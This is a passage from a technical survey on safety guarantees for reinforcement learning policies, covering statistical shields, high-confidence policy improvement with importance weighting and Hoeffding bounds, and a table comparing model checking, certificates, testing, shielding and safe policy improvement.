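A compromise is to use a statistical shield, which allows actions with a small risk. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the errors of these shields accumulate, which makes them unsuitable for long tasks. If each action is safe with probability 99.9%, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe only about 37% of the time.

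A shield also can't make a policy finish its task, because standing still never violates a safety requirement. The designer can combine a shield with a certificate for the rest of the specification. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy did this for a room whose temperature must always stay safe and must repeatedly become hot if it repeatedly becomes cold. Their solver found a controller and a certificate in 4.6 seconds when it was given the safe set, and in 28.6 seconds when it also had to find that set.

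### Accepting only changes that help

Sometimes a developer wants to improve a policy that is already in use and performs acceptably, without risking a worse one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a method for this that uses records of past runs under the old policy. The program uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence limit on the candidate's expected return. It accepts the candidate only if this limit is above a required minimum, such as the old policy's return. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in place. Testing the candidate on separate data prevents the selection problem that arises with the 100 checkpoints.

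The program evaluates the candidate without running it, by reweighting the old runs. It weights each run's return by the probability that the candidate would take the same actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. Suppose the courier's old policy chooses the stairs and the ramp equally often and succeeds in 95% of runs, and the candidate always takes the ramp. Ramp runs get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and stair runs get a weight of 0. The weighted returns average about 1, which is the candidate's true success rate.

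With n test runs and a 5% chance of error, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the lower limit at

average − 2 · √(log(20)/(2n))

The candidate's advantage is 0.05, so the program needs about 2,400 test runs before the limit is likely to exceed 0.95. Longer tasks need far more data because the weights multiply across steps. If the old policy chooses at random at 20 junctions and the candidate always turns right, only about one old run in a million matches the candidate, and that run gets a weight of about a million. Thomas and colleagues also offer tests that need less data, but these only approximately guarantee the error rate.

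The chance of error applies to each update separately, so with 20 independent updates at 5% each, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can reach 64%.

A related method by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) builds a model of the environment from the data and improves the policy within that model. Wherever the data contain too few attempts at an action, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of taking it. For example, if the method requires 50 attempts, five lucky trips up the stairs don't change the courier's probability of taking them.

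With high probability, the new policy is then at most slightly worse than the old one, but the worst-case bound requires a lot of data. For an environment with five states and two actions, at γ = 0.99 and with returns of at most 1, it takes about 300 million attempts at an action before the bound limits the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence. This figure excludes any improvement the method finds in its model, which can offset the loss.

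Both methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced the old decisions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of an airline whose ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays. If the data don't record the season, a program may wrongly learn that higher prices increase sales, and more data of the same kind would increase its confidence in that error.

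These methods also protect the expected return, not the probability of satisfying the specification. Under Hahn and colleagues' sink reward, switching to a policy with a higher expected reward can lower that probability to 0, and a program with plenty of data would still accept the switch because it raises the expected reward. The developer can avoid this by setting a deadline for the task and giving a reward of 1 for each run that satisfies the specification in time, so that the expected return equals the probability of satisfying it by the deadline.

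### The approaches compared

The table lists model checking and certificates separately, because they prove things about a finished policy under different conditions.

| Approach | Assumptions | Scale | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | all transition probabilities are known | finite models small enough to compute | any LTL formula, with an exact probability |
| Supermartingale certificates | the dynamics and the noise are known | up to 5 dimensions with a complete proof | mainly reach-avoid for neural policies; any LTL formula for simple controllers |
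| Testing | test runs are independent and resemble real use | policies of any size; about 3/q runs to show a failure rate below q | violations that appear in a finite run |
| Shielding | the model includes every possible transition, and the system starts in a safe state | small abstract models, or about 5 dimensions with numerical methods | safety only |
| Safe policy improvement | the data record past decisions and everything that influenced them | short tasks, or few states with a lot of data | expected return compared with the old policy |

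Testing and safe policy improvement work without a model of the environment, but they cover only finite runs or expected returns. The other approaches can cover infinite runs because they start from a model. As the two-button example showed, samples alone can't replace a model. A proof that a robot will stay safe forever therefore depends on how accurate the model is, which people can check only with a finite number of observations.
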